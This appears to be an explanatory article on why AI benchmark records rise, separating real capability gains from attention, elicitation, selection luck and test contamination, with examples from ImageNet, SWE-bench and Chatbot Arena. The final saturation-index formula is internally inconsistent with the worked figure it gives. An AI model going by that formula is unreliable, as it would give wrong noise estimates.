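# Researcher attention and real capability gains in AI benchmark records

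## What does a benchmark record measure, and how does attention enter it?

An AI benchmark is a shared set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Research groups run their systems on these problems and publish the results. The benchmark record, or state of the art, is the best score reported so far. Developers quote records when they release a model, and people usually take a rising record as a sign that AI is becoming more capable, which it often is. But a record also rises when more people work on the benchmark, when they spend longer adjusting a system to it, or when they submit more attempts, and the published score alone does not distinguish between these causes.

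Researcher attention means the number of people and teams working on a benchmark. Studies usually approximate it by counting papers, submissions or prize entrants. Tuning effort means the trials, computing time and labour used in adjusting a system to raise one score.

### From test set to record curve

Builders split a collection of data into a training set and a test set. They may do whatever they like with the training set, and a ranking on the test set decides who did best. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out that, according to statistical theory, the test set should have been kept secret, but machine-learning researchers published theirs and reused them for years.

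*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces the practice to the 1960s, when the Bell Labs researcher Highleyman offered to post a set of 1,800 handwritten letters and digits to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. Before that, inventors of recognition methods had mostly tested their own work. When Highleyman and a colleague ran one published method on the new characters, it recognised 19.6% of them, compared with the 78.4% its inventors had reported.

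The ImageNet challenge, which ran yearly from 2010 to 2017, is probably the most familiar benchmark. Entrants trained a system on about 1.2 million photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories, and used it to label a separate set of test photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how entrants sent their predictions to an evaluation server and learned the results at the end of the competition. The measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a system's five guesses was right.

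| Year | Teams, all tasks | Winning error | Second-best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| 2014 | 36 | 6.7% | 7.3% |

A leaderboard is a ranked list of such results. A record curve plots the best result to date against time, and it can move in only one direction because a worse score never replaces a better one. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) continues the ImageNet series with error rates of 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person.

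The table also shows why a correlation between attention and progress cannot establish which came first. Only six teams entered in 2012, and the large drop that year came from one of them, a University of Toronto group using a deep neural network. The other five all did worse than the 2011 winner, so without Toronto the record would not have moved that year. Most entrants in 2013 used networks of the same kind, and nine teams beat the winning score from 2012. (The organisers changed some categories between years, so the comparison is approximate.) In this case, attention followed the breakthrough and then helped to extend it.

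### Five sources of a higher score

A benchmark record can rise for five reasons, which differ in whether attention to the benchmark increases their effect and whether they produce a better system.

| Source | Grows with attention to the benchmark? | Real improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Only indirectly | Yes, on many tasks |
| Task-specific gain | Yes | Yes, on this kind of task |
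| Elicitation | Yes | Yes, for users with the same set-up |
| Luck in selection | Yes | No |
| Contamination | Yes, as questions spread online | No, or only in part |

General capability is ability that carries over to tasks nobody specially prepared the system for. The main evidence is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding. A related Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found that a single weighted sum of scores captures about half of the variation in the data.

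These correlations somewhat overstate the evidence for general capability. Models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlations. Epoch AI also points out that the pattern would look the same if abilities were unrelated and developers simply paid to improve all of them at once. A second, much weaker pattern in the scores fits that explanation: Anthropic's Claude models do especially well on tasks where a model operates software by itself, and less well on vision and advanced mathematics, which matches the company's apparent priorities. Part of what looks like general capability may therefore be a collection of task-specific gains.

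A task-specific gain improves performance on the kind of task a benchmark tests, but not on other kinds. Hardt compares a model with more task-specific preparation to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam. The comparison is a little harsh, because a system trained heavily on reading charts does read them better, which is useful to people who have charts to read.

Elicitation is work done after training to get the best performance from a model, such as writing better prompts or adding tools. Anthropic's April 2026 technical report on Claude Mythos Preview gives examples. On FigQA, a test of reading figures from biology papers, the model scored 79.7% unaided and 89.0% when it could run image-analysis code. The older Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 58.5% to 75.1%.

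The four FigQA scores show why there is no unique way to split a record into parts. The score rises by 30.5 points from the old model without tools to the new model with them. If we change the model first, the model accounts for 21.2 points and the tools for 9.3. If we add the tools first, the tools account for 16.6 points and the model for 13.9. Both splits are correct, and they differ because the tools helped the old, weaker model more.

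Outsiders can seldom do even this calculation. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, lists prompting, tools and updated graders among the things that can change a score between one model and the next. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) reports that only 13% of the documents it examined stated an elicitation budget.

Benchmark scores partly reflect luck because they vary from run to run. Over five runs on SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software repairs with screenshots, Mythos Preview scored between 56.4% and 61.4%. Anthropic reported the average, 59.0%. Reporting the best run instead would have added 2.4 points for the same system. A record is the highest score reported by anyone in the field, so it is likely to reflect luck as well as ability. This bias, called the winner's curse, grows with the number of attempts.

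Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It has become hard to avoid because developers train on huge collections of text from the internet, where popular benchmarks circulate. One such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 repair jobs from open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports tests of leading models from three companies, and each model could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem text for some jobs. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes the gains from looser forms of contamination as partly shallow but does not call them illusory.

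### Attention to the field and attention to one benchmark

When more people work in AI research as a whole, methods improve for everyone. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) note in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that the convolutional networks behind the ImageNet results were later applied to text, and that transformers later spread from text to images. Either method could have improved results on a benchmark nobody was working on, the next time somebody tried it. Attention to one benchmark has a narrower effect. It leads to repeated tuning on that test, extra submissions and training data made to resemble its questions.

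The two overlap, because work on a single benchmark can produce a widely useful method, as work on ImageNet did. Hardt describes a test of this. Researchers built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it, and retrained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, so researchers competing on ImageNet had found designs that really were better. But a record curve plots accuracy figures, which, unlike the rankings, do not carry over even between similar datasets.

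A neglected benchmark can serve as a control if a thousand researchers join a single other benchmark. But if they join the field and improve methods everywhere, both records rise, and the difference between the two curves will leave out most of the effect of the added attention.

### Why a flat curve has several explanations

Ott and colleagues studied record curves using results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from the website Papers With Code. They kept the 1,079 curves, from 654 benchmarks, that had at least five entries over at least a year, and used an algorithm to group them by shape. The largest group, with 460 curves, shows steady growth, as on ImageNet. Another 378 level off early, as on UCF101, a set of video clips of human actions. The remaining 241 stay flat for a long time and then rise in a burst, as on PROTEINS, a protein classification task.

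A plateau can mean that methods have stalled. It can also mean that researchers have lost interest, or that scores have reached the benchmark's ceiling, which is saturation. Ott and colleagues name all three causes, and the curve looks the same under each. Their own measure of progress makes the difficulty plain. They express each step of a record as a share of the whole rise:

r = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first record)

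The scale uses the last record as the ceiling because nobody knows the true one. Wrong labels in a test set, for instance, can put 100% out of reach. As a result, a benchmark that everyone abandoned at 60% and one that reached its real limit at 97% both end at the top of the scale. A burst of progress is also hard to interpret. Ott and colleagues suggest that it may mark a late breakthrough, but a sudden inflow of researchers could produce the same curve.

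Results below the record might help show whether researchers lost interest, since a stream of failed attempts would rule that out. But the data are thin. Ott and colleagues estimated from a sample of papers that Papers With Code held only about a third of all record-setting results, so a benchmark that looks abandoned may just be badly documented. Requiring five entries also excludes the most neglected benchmarks before the sorting begins. The 378 early plateaus are therefore a poor guide to how often researchers simply lose interest.

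Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best model on each of 60 language benchmarks with the gap that chance alone might produce. They rated saturation high or very high on 29 benchmarks because the leading models' scores were so close. But five weak models all scoring about 30% would get the same rating. They call that case stagnation, and concede that it is often difficult to distinguish from saturation because good estimates of noise and of ceilings are rare.

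SWE-bench Verified shows that a reasonable interpretation of a plateau can be wrong. In the six months to February 2026, its record rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, more slowly than before. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems that its o3 model could not solve reliably, and judged that 59.4% of the audited problems, about 82, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. If all of these were impossible, the maximum score would be about 84%, just above the record.

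In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview. That leaves only about 30 failures, so the model must have passed at least about 50 of the faulty problems. The faults may have been less serious than they looked, or the model may have remembered what the tests required. Anthropic removed the problems that any of its models seemed to have memorised and found that the new model's 13-point lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. It concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, but accepted that the model may have memorised some of the harder problems. The record, which in February seemed to have plateaued early, now showed a plateau followed by a sharp rise.

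### The record at constant effort

The useful quantity is effort-adjusted progress, which is how much the record would have risen if attention and tuning effort had stayed at their starting level. Nobody can observe it directly, because each benchmark has only one history.

Take two invented benchmarks, Alder and Birch. Both records stand at 50% in the first year and at 70% three years later, with identical scores in between. Ten teams work on Alder every year. Birch also starts with ten, then becomes fashionable and ends with two hundred. Suppose that someone could see where the points came from:

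| Source of gain, in points | Alder | Birch, as it happened | Birch, with ten teams throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| Task-specific gain | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Elicitation | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Luck in selection | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Contamination | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total rise | 20 | 20 | 9 |

In the last column, only Birch's teams are held constant, and the rest of the field continues as before. Holding the whole field constant would also shrink the general-capability row, and Alder's with it.

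With constant effort, Alder would still reach 70%, but Birch would reach only 59%. The extra teams working on Birch account for the 11-point difference. Eight of those points reflect better performance on the kind of task Birch tests, which the teams worked to achieve and users could benefit from. The other three come from luck and leaked answers. Birch's curve is likely to rise more slowly as soon as new teams stop arriving, but a forecaster who had only the two curves would extend both in the same way.

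## How far can a record rise just because more people try?

Suppose that several teams each build a system with a true accuracy of 80%, meaning that it would get 80% right over an endless supply of questions. The test has only 1,000. Some of these will happen to suit a system and others will not, so its score usually misses 80% by a little. The typical size of the miss, or standard error, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or 1.26 percentage points

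A single system is about as likely to score above 80% as below it, but the best of many is almost certain to score above it. If F(x) is the probability that one system scores x or less, the probability that N independent systems all do so is F(x) to the power N, and this gives the distribution of the best score. When individual scores follow a bell curve, the average of that distribution is

expected best score = true accuracy + m(N) × standard error

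where the multiplier m(N) depends only on the number of systems.

| Independent systems | m(N) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 81.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 83.2% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 84.1% |

A thousand teams could therefore raise this record by four points without anyone building a better system. The rise slows quickly. Going from one system to ten adds 1.9 points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.9. A longer test reduces the rise. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.4 points, and the best of a thousand systems would score about 81.3%.

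The same formula applies to one team that tries N settings and publishes the best result, and some corrections for tuned systems build on it. The formula does not account for what teams learn about a test set by using it repeatedly.

Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, give the extreme case of programs that predict the toss of a fair coin. In the long run, no program can do better than 50%. The chance that a given program gets at least 18 of 20 tosses right is 0.0002, but among 1,000 independent programs, the chance that at least one does is 0.18. Anyone who saw only that program's score would think it could predict coin tosses.

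### Systems that share their luck

Real systems are not independent. They answer the same questions, and many teams train on the same data or start from the same published model, so their systems tend to fail on the same items. If a test set happens to be easy, all scores go up together, and this shared luck does not help anyone to come first. When every pair of scores has the correlation r, the formula becomes

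expected best score = true accuracy + √(1 − r) × m(N) × standard error

Møllersen and Holsbø use a correlation of 0.36 between leading ImageNet models, which would lower the expected best score among our 1,000 systems from 84.1% to 83.3%. They base this figure on an average accuracy of 75.6% and on the finding that two such models are right or wrong together on 85% of the images. But their formula gives a correlation of about 0.59 for these inputs, which would lower the expected best score to 82.6%.

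Differences in quality also reduce the bias, since a weak system needs a lot of luck to win. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated contests among 1,000 systems on 3,000 test items, where the best system had a true accuracy of 90%. The expected record was 91.7% when the systems were equal and independent, 91.4% when they were correlated, 91.3% when they were unequal, and 91.0% when they were both correlated and unequal. Møllersen and Holsbø suggest that records are most inflated in young fields, where teams try many different methods, and less inflated once everybody uses variants of one model.

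A lucky record also makes later progress harder to see. In the contest between equal and independent systems, a newcomer with a true accuracy of about 91.1% is clearly better than the rest but has only about a one-in-ten chance of reaching the expected record of 91.7%. The record on a crowded benchmark can therefore stay flat for a while even though methods are improving.

### When the systems really differ

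So far the whole gain has been spurious. If the systems differ in true accuracy, more attempts will also turn up better systems. Take 100 independent systems whose true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 1.26 points, exactly as much as luck makes their scores vary. The expected best score is now 84.5%. The winner's true accuracy will be about 82.2% on average, so on a fresh set of questions it would lose a little over two points. In general, for bell-shaped distributions,

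real share of the gain = variance of true accuracy / (variance of true accuracy + variance due to luck)

which is one half here. The number of systems does not appear in this formula. As long as newcomers resemble the teams already there, a larger crowd produces real and spurious gains in the same proportion. Some of the real gain also gets lost. The system with the highest true accuracy among the hundred would reach about 83.2%, a point more than the average winner, because luck often puts a weaker system first.

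Charness and Gerchak, in *Participation Rates and Maximal Performance* (1996), showed that the expected best performance in a group rises roughly with the logarithm of its size, by about 0.7 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. They used this to explain why Russians and men dominated chess. Bilalić and colleagues, in *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?* (2009), attributed 96% of the performance gap between the 100 best German men and the 100 best German women to the larger number of men who play.

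Critics point out that the calculation assumes the two groups are equally good on average. Among young American players, boys have higher ratings on entry at every level of play, which the number of players of each sex cannot explain. *Gender differences in SCRABBLE performance and associated engagement in purposeful practice activities* lists other proposed explanations, including different responses to competitive pressure and the effect of negative stereotypes on women's play. The same problem applies to AI benchmarks, because teams that join a fashionable benchmark late may be weaker or stronger than the first teams.

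Correcting a record requires estimating how much of the spread in scores is luck. Møllersen and Holsbø adapt a standard statistical tool, the James–Stein estimator, which pulls all scores towards a common value, and pulls harder when luck could explain most of their spread. They choose the common value so that, if the shrunken scores were the true abilities, a rerun of the contest would on average reproduce the observed record. The highest shrunken score is their estimate of the best true ability. In the four simulated contests, this cautious correction reduced the record's overestimate from between 1.1 and 1.7 points to between 0.5 and 1.3 points.

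They then tried it on three contests from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. In a contest to predict obesity risk, with 3,558 teams, the correction lowers the best accuracy from 91.2% to 90.5%. That is a small change, but about a quarter of the teams scored above the corrected figure, so the order at the top means little. In a contest to recognise diseases of the cassava plant, the winner scored 91.3% and the next team 90.4%, on about 15,000 images. A lead that large is unlikely to be luck, and the correction does not suit a contest with such an outlier.

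The third contest, on skin cancer, scored systems by AUC, the probability that a system rates a random melanoma as more suspicious than a random harmless spot. The correction lowers the winning AUC from 0.949 to 0.899. A large correction is plausible, because only about 130 of the 7,687 test images showed a melanoma. But almost two thirds of the teams scored above 0.899. If no team's true AUC was higher than that, independent luck should have lifted at most about half of them above it. Either the test images were easy for every team or the correction is too strong. Møllersen and Holsbø accept that their assumption of independence exaggerates the bias.

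### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test several unreleased variants of a model there and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten between January and March. The study found no private variants from academic laboratories.

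To measure the advantage of multiple submissions, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in roughly a quarter of such pairs. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Singh and colleagues also simulated choosing the best of many variants, but their reported results are inconsistent. The main text gives a gain of about 50 points for the best of 20, while a summary gives about 100 points for the best of only ten.

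Arena, which runs the site, replied that the simulated gain depends entirely on the spread assumed between variants. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, counts only the noise in variants' ratings as bias, not the real differences between them. This bias grows slowly with the number of variants and disappears as new votes come in.

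Much of the disagreement is about whether to count what a developer gains by finding a better variant. Singh and colleagues simulated variants of differing quality, so their 50 points include that gain. Arena simulated identical variants, which excludes it. Arena is right that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job, but a rival with equally good methods and only one variant would still tend to rank lower. A variant that wins votes on Arena also may not be better at anything else.

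Singh and colleagues have some evidence on this last point. They trained a model on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% lifted its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style questions. Other tasks benefited little, as one would expect of a task-specific gain. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the size of the gain in human votes is unknown.

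After the dispute, LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, adopted a rule that when more than ten models are in private testing at the same time, the resulting score is provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in after release. The new votes should remove most of the noise, but not the advantage of choosing from many variants. A fixed test set gets no new votes, so a lucky score on it stands until somebody beats it.

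Many leaderboards rank models by average score alone. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten of them, taking up to 20 leading models from each, and compared the models in pairs. For each pair he asked whether the model with the better average

- led by more than 0.2 standard deviations of the difference between the two models across tasks,
- won on more than 60% of the tasks, and
- would keep its lead if one removed the fifth of the tasks that favoured it most.

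About 52% of the 1,702 pairs failed at least one test. The share ranged from 39% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, to 75% on a collection of forecasting tasks. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, which include the record holder.

Oh's result shows that the top place often depends on which tasks the builders happened to include, and when many models are close together, a little luck is enough to decide which one holds it. But these failures do not measure luck, because a model that is much better at a few tasks and slightly worse at the rest may fail even though its strengths are real. Oh also did not examine how many attempts lay behind each score.

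### How many records to expect

More attempts also make records more frequent. Suppose that attempts come one at a time from a distribution that never changes. The tenth attempt sets a record if it is the best of the first ten, and since each of the ten is equally likely to be the best, the chance is one in ten. The nth attempt has a chance of 1/n, so the expected number of records after n attempts is

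1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

The expected number of records is 2.9 after ten attempts, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. With a constant number of attempts per year, records soon become rare.

The picture changes when the crowd grows. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, reviews a model that Yang proposed in 1975 to explain why Olympic records fall so often. The chance that a period brings a new record equals its share of all attempts made so far. If attempts per period grow by a factor g, this share tends to

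1 − 1/g

If the number of attempts doubles every year, a new record will come about every two years indefinitely, even if nobody's methods improve. Yang estimated that the population of potential Olympic athletes grew by 8% between one Games and the next. That growth alone would give each event a 7% chance of a new record at each Games, or about one record every 54 years. Actual records came much faster, so Yang concluded that population growth was not the main cause.

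The same calculation can be applied to ImageNet, which had 11 teams in 2010 and then 4, 6, 24 and 36 over the next four years. If every team had made one equally promising attempt and methods had not improved, the chances of a new record in those four years would have been 4/15, 6/21, 24/45 and 36/81. Records were set in all four years, which would have had about a 2% chance of happening. The chance of records in both 2013 and 2014 would have been 24%. These estimates are rough because the counts include teams that entered only other tasks. The new records in 2013 and 2014 are therefore weak evidence of progress, and the fall in error from 16.4% to 6.7% over those two years is much better evidence.

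Krug also describes a model in which the number of contestants stays the same and everyone improves by an amount c per period. Here, too, records arrive at a steady rate in the long run. For one common distribution of results, the Gumbel distribution, the rate is

1 − e^(−c/b)

where b measures the spread of results. This equals Yang's rate when g = e^(c/b), and in that case the best result of each period follows exactly the same distribution in both models. No analysis of the winning scores, however clever, could then separate a growing crowd from improving methods.

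The results of ordinary contestants could help show whether a record rose because methods improved or only because more people tried, since the average contestant gets better only if methods improve. *On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) uses the New York City Marathon to show how much these other results can add. The course record fell by 15% in the first five years and by only another 5% over the next forty, but the times of the top hundred finishers changed a good deal in that later period. From the early 1980s they became slower on average and more spread out, so fewer runners finished close to the winner.

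Berdahl and colleagues also tested Yang's model on 171 series of records from sport, games, biology and technology. In about 35% of the series, the waiting times between records were clearly inconsistent with the model. The other series were compatible with it but implied growth rates of at most 0.8%, which suggests that population growth only partly explains their records.

### The shrinking size of records

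Forecasters also want to know how large the next record will be. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, up to November 2021. Most benchmarks had only a few records, so they first studied 1,731 records in 25 categories of speedruns, which are attempts to finish a video game as fast as possible.

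For machine learning they converted each record error rate R into log-odds, L(R) = ln(R / (1 − R)), so that a step from 2% to 1% error counts for more than one from 42% to 41%. Their law for the improvement that follows record number t is

ln[L(R at record t) − L(R at record t + 1)] = α + β ln t + random error

For speedruns, where R is the record time, the left side is ln[ln(R at record t / R at record t + 1)]. The coefficient α sets the size of the first improvement, and β sets how fast later improvements shrink.

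| Data | α | β | Tenth improvement as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, 254 benchmarks | −1.545 | −0.573 | 27% |
| Speedruns, first 10 records | −2.029 | −1.297 | 5% |
| Speedruns, first 50 records | −2.484 | −0.934 | 12% |

On a benchmark that starts at 50% error, a typical first improvement would reduce the error to 44.7%. A typical tenth improvement, if it also started from 50%, would reduce it only to 48.6%. Improvements vary widely around these values, and the top of the range that contains 95% of them is about 50 times the bottom.

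If β is below −1, all future improvements add up to a finite total and the record approaches a fixed limit. The speedrun estimates lie on both sides of −1. The machine-learning estimate is well above it, and Erdil and Sevilla conclude that the benchmarks were still far from their limits. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because most of the series are short and a formula in which improvements shrink exponentially predicted the last record almost as well as the power law, with an average error of 17.3% against 16.9%. A forecast of no improvement had an error of 24.0%. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a summary of the paper, acknowledges that the evidence for a power law in machine learning is not definitive.

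The main weakness for the question of attention is that t counts records rather than time, researchers or attempts. If the distribution and the rate of attempts stayed constant, the wait for each new record should be about 2.7 times as long as the previous one, and ten records should take roughly 12,000 attempts. Erdil and Sevilla found that records in both data sets came at roughly even intervals, or at intervals that lengthened only slowly. So either attempts were becoming more frequent or the methods were improving, and probably both.

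They considered adding exponential growth in attempts to the model, but objected that anyone free to choose both the growth rate and the distribution can fit any record curve. That is a good reason to distrust such a fit when the number of attempts is unknown. Actual counts of submissions or teams would determine the growth rate, leaving only the distribution to choose. As it stands, the law gives the same forecast whether a benchmark's tenth record came after forty submissions or ten thousand.

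## Do popular benchmarks improve faster than neglected ones?

If researcher attention improves benchmark records, popular benchmarks should improve faster than neglected ones. A few studies allow some version of this comparison. Gains were unusually large on the most popular language benchmarks of the late 2010s, but otherwise the links between popularity and progress are weak. Whether this is evidence against an effect of attention depends on how the studies measured attention and progress and how they chose their benchmarks.

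### Five proxies for attention

Nobody keeps a tally of the hours that people spend on a benchmark, so studies count something easier.

| Proxy | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Publications that use the benchmark's data | Failed attempts that nobody wrote up |
| Leaderboard entries | Results that teams chose to submit | Trials before submission, and teams that never submit |
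| Citations | Papers that refer to the benchmark's founding paper | Work by people who do not publish |
| Mentions in model reports | Developers who published a score | The effort behind the score, and any scores held back |
| Prize entrants | Teams that took part in a contest | Work outside the contest, and differences in effort between teams |

Some of these counts also include work unrelated to the record. Papers With Code, the website behind several of the studies, searched new papers for the names of datasets. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, by Koch, Denton and colleagues, found the results noisy because the site could link a paper to a dataset that the paper only named several times. Researchers also reuse datasets for new purposes. For example, they now also use ImageNet to test programs that generate images, so a count of all papers that use ImageNet overstates the work on its original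 record.

Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of attention. Akhtar and colleagues counted citations for each of their 60 benchmarks. One of these, AIME 2025, consists of problems from a school mathematics contest and has no founding paper to cite. Another, MATH-500, is a selection of 500 problems from an older collection, and the 2,398 citations counted for it are to the paper that introduced the whole collection.

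The number of leaderboard entries is not the number of teams, though it looks like a more direct measure of attention. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, examined every entry on two SWE-bench leaderboards up to 18 September 2025. The 133 entries on SWE-bench Verified came from only 59 distinct approaches, and several of the latest entries were the same simple agent, which its developers had run with different language models. One entry can also represent a lot of work. Meta's 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena would have added one entry to a public ranking if Meta had published only the best.

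### Work that companies do not publish

All five proxies leave out most of what happens inside companies, which now do much of the work. Martinez and Franch compared SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 repair jobs from the same source. Companies made up 58% of the submitters across the two leaderboards, or 79% counting partnerships between companies and universities.

| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
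|---|---|---|
| Entries | 79 | 133 |
| Share from companies alone | 41% | 56% |
| Share from academic groups alone | 32% | 32% |
| Share with closed source code | 33% | 38% |
| Best company score | 60.0% | 76.8% |
| Best academic score | 60.3% | 67.6% |

Small companies were the most numerous group on Verified, where 17 of them supplied 33 entries. Large publicly traded companies supplied 25 entries there, compared with seven on Lite.

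Even these figures leave out the work of training the language models, which may be the most important. Most entrants wrote software around a model that somebody else had trained, often one of Anthropic's Claude models. On Verified, entries that used only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a median score of 51.6%, compared with 62.4% for those that used only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 71% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Submitters were improving their own software over the same period, so the models may not explain the whole rise. But Anthropic's work to make its models better at repairing software helped everyone who built on them, and the leaderboard counts only the few entries that Anthropic submitted itself.

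Counts of papers and citations were probably a better guide to attention in 2015 than they are now, because more of the work was public then. The older studies below use data from that period, but the most thorough study is from 2026.

### How unevenly attention is spread

Researchers use some benchmarks far more than others. Ott and colleagues counted the papers that used each dataset whose first results on Papers With Code dated from 2018. The most-used 22% of datasets in language processing accounted for as many papers as all the others combined, and in computer vision the most-used 21% did. When they included datasets of every age, the figures fell to 10% for language processing and 5% for computer vision.

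Koch and colleagues studied the same unevenness within research communities, such as the people who work on facial recognition. Their data covered 26,691 papers, 2,063 datasets and 133 tasks. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for inequality of income:

G = average difference in use between two datasets / (2 × average use per dataset)

They then multiplied G by n / (n − 1), where n is the number of datasets, to correct a bias in small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median across tasks was 0.60, the value for a task whose five datasets were used 56, 22, 12, 6 and 4 times. The Gini coefficient for incomes in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures, is 0.63.

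Concentration also increased. Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after adjusting for the size and age of each task. The change was smaller in language processing, and its size and direction depended on the statistical model. If attention speeds up records, a growing share of the field's effort has been going to benchmarks whose records overstate the pace of progress elsewhere. But neither Koch and colleagues nor Ott and colleagues compared their popularity counts with how fast the records improved.

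*Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) examines who sets benchmark records. It links around 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks to the papers that reported them, and groups the researchers and institutions into communities. Communities that were mixed, spanned several institutions and persisted were more likely to improve the record. Ott and colleagues describe these communities as mostly American or Asian universities working with companies such as Google or Facebook.

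Perseverance might help because a group that keeps returning to a benchmark makes more attempts and learns from the earlier ones. Alternatively, early success may encourage a group to return. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found which kinds of attention are associated with progress, but all 25 benchmarks were popular, so there is no neglected group to compare with. They also warn against extending the results to other benchmarks.

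### Submissions and the gap to human accuracy

*Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019) compares language benchmarks that had both a public leaderboard and a figure for human accuracy. It plots each benchmark's number of submissions against the remaining gap between the best system and people, using data from October 2019.

Among benchmarks with few submissions, the gaps varied widely and had no visible relation to popularity. On the few benchmarks with many more submissions, systems had overtaken people. Progress was greatest on the two most popular, SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0, in which a system answers questions about a passage of text. A few extra submissions may therefore make no visible difference while a very large number does, although this rests on a handful of benchmarks.

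The gap to human accuracy is a poor measure of progress because it depends on where the systems started and how human accuracy was measured. Human accuracy on SQuAD 1.1 was 77.0%, largely because the scoring rule marked people wrong when they left unnecessary words out of their answers. A system that learned the expected format could score higher than people without understanding the passages any better. On RACE, a reading test, crowd workers scored 73.5% and experts 94.5%, so the choice of comparison group changes the gap by 21 points.

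Popular benchmarks also differed from neglected ones in other ways. SQuAD 1.1 had more than 100,000 examples, which suited the neural networks of the time. Storks and colleagues found some of the highest scores and largest improvements on benchmarks of that size, and little improvement on those with fewer than 1,000 examples, though the overall correlation with size was not statistically significant. A large dataset can both attract researchers and make their task easier, so submissions and progress could rise together even if the extra submissions contributed nothing to that progress.

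Two of their cases show how little one can conclude from a single point on such a plot. In SWAG, a system picks the most plausible continuation of a description. The task was hard for the best systems when it came out in 2018, but BERT, a new general-purpose language model that nobody had developed for SWAG, soon solved it. In the Story Cloze Test, a system picks the plausible ending of a short story, and the record was still well below human accuracy after several years. One team had shown that a program could get up to 72.4% right by looking at the two endings alone. The last submission was more than a year old by October 2019, and Storks and colleagues suspect that researchers had lost interest. If so, the flaw in the test may be the reason, and nobody knows how much the record would have improved if they had kept working on it.

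### Citations, model reports and crowded top scores

In the most systematic study, Akhtar and colleagues related the saturation of benchmarks to 14 other properties. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added some from highly cited papers and a few more to fill gaps, for instance in languages other than English.

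Their saturation index turns the gap between the best and fifth-best scores into a single number in three steps, where n is the number of test questions:

noise = √[(best × (1 − best) + fifth × (1 − fifth)) / √n]

R = (best − fifth) / noise

index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when chance could explain the gap between the first and fifth models, and close to 0 when the gap is many times larger than the noise. On MATH-500, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth scored 98.2%. The noise is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92, which Akhtar and colleagues class as very high.

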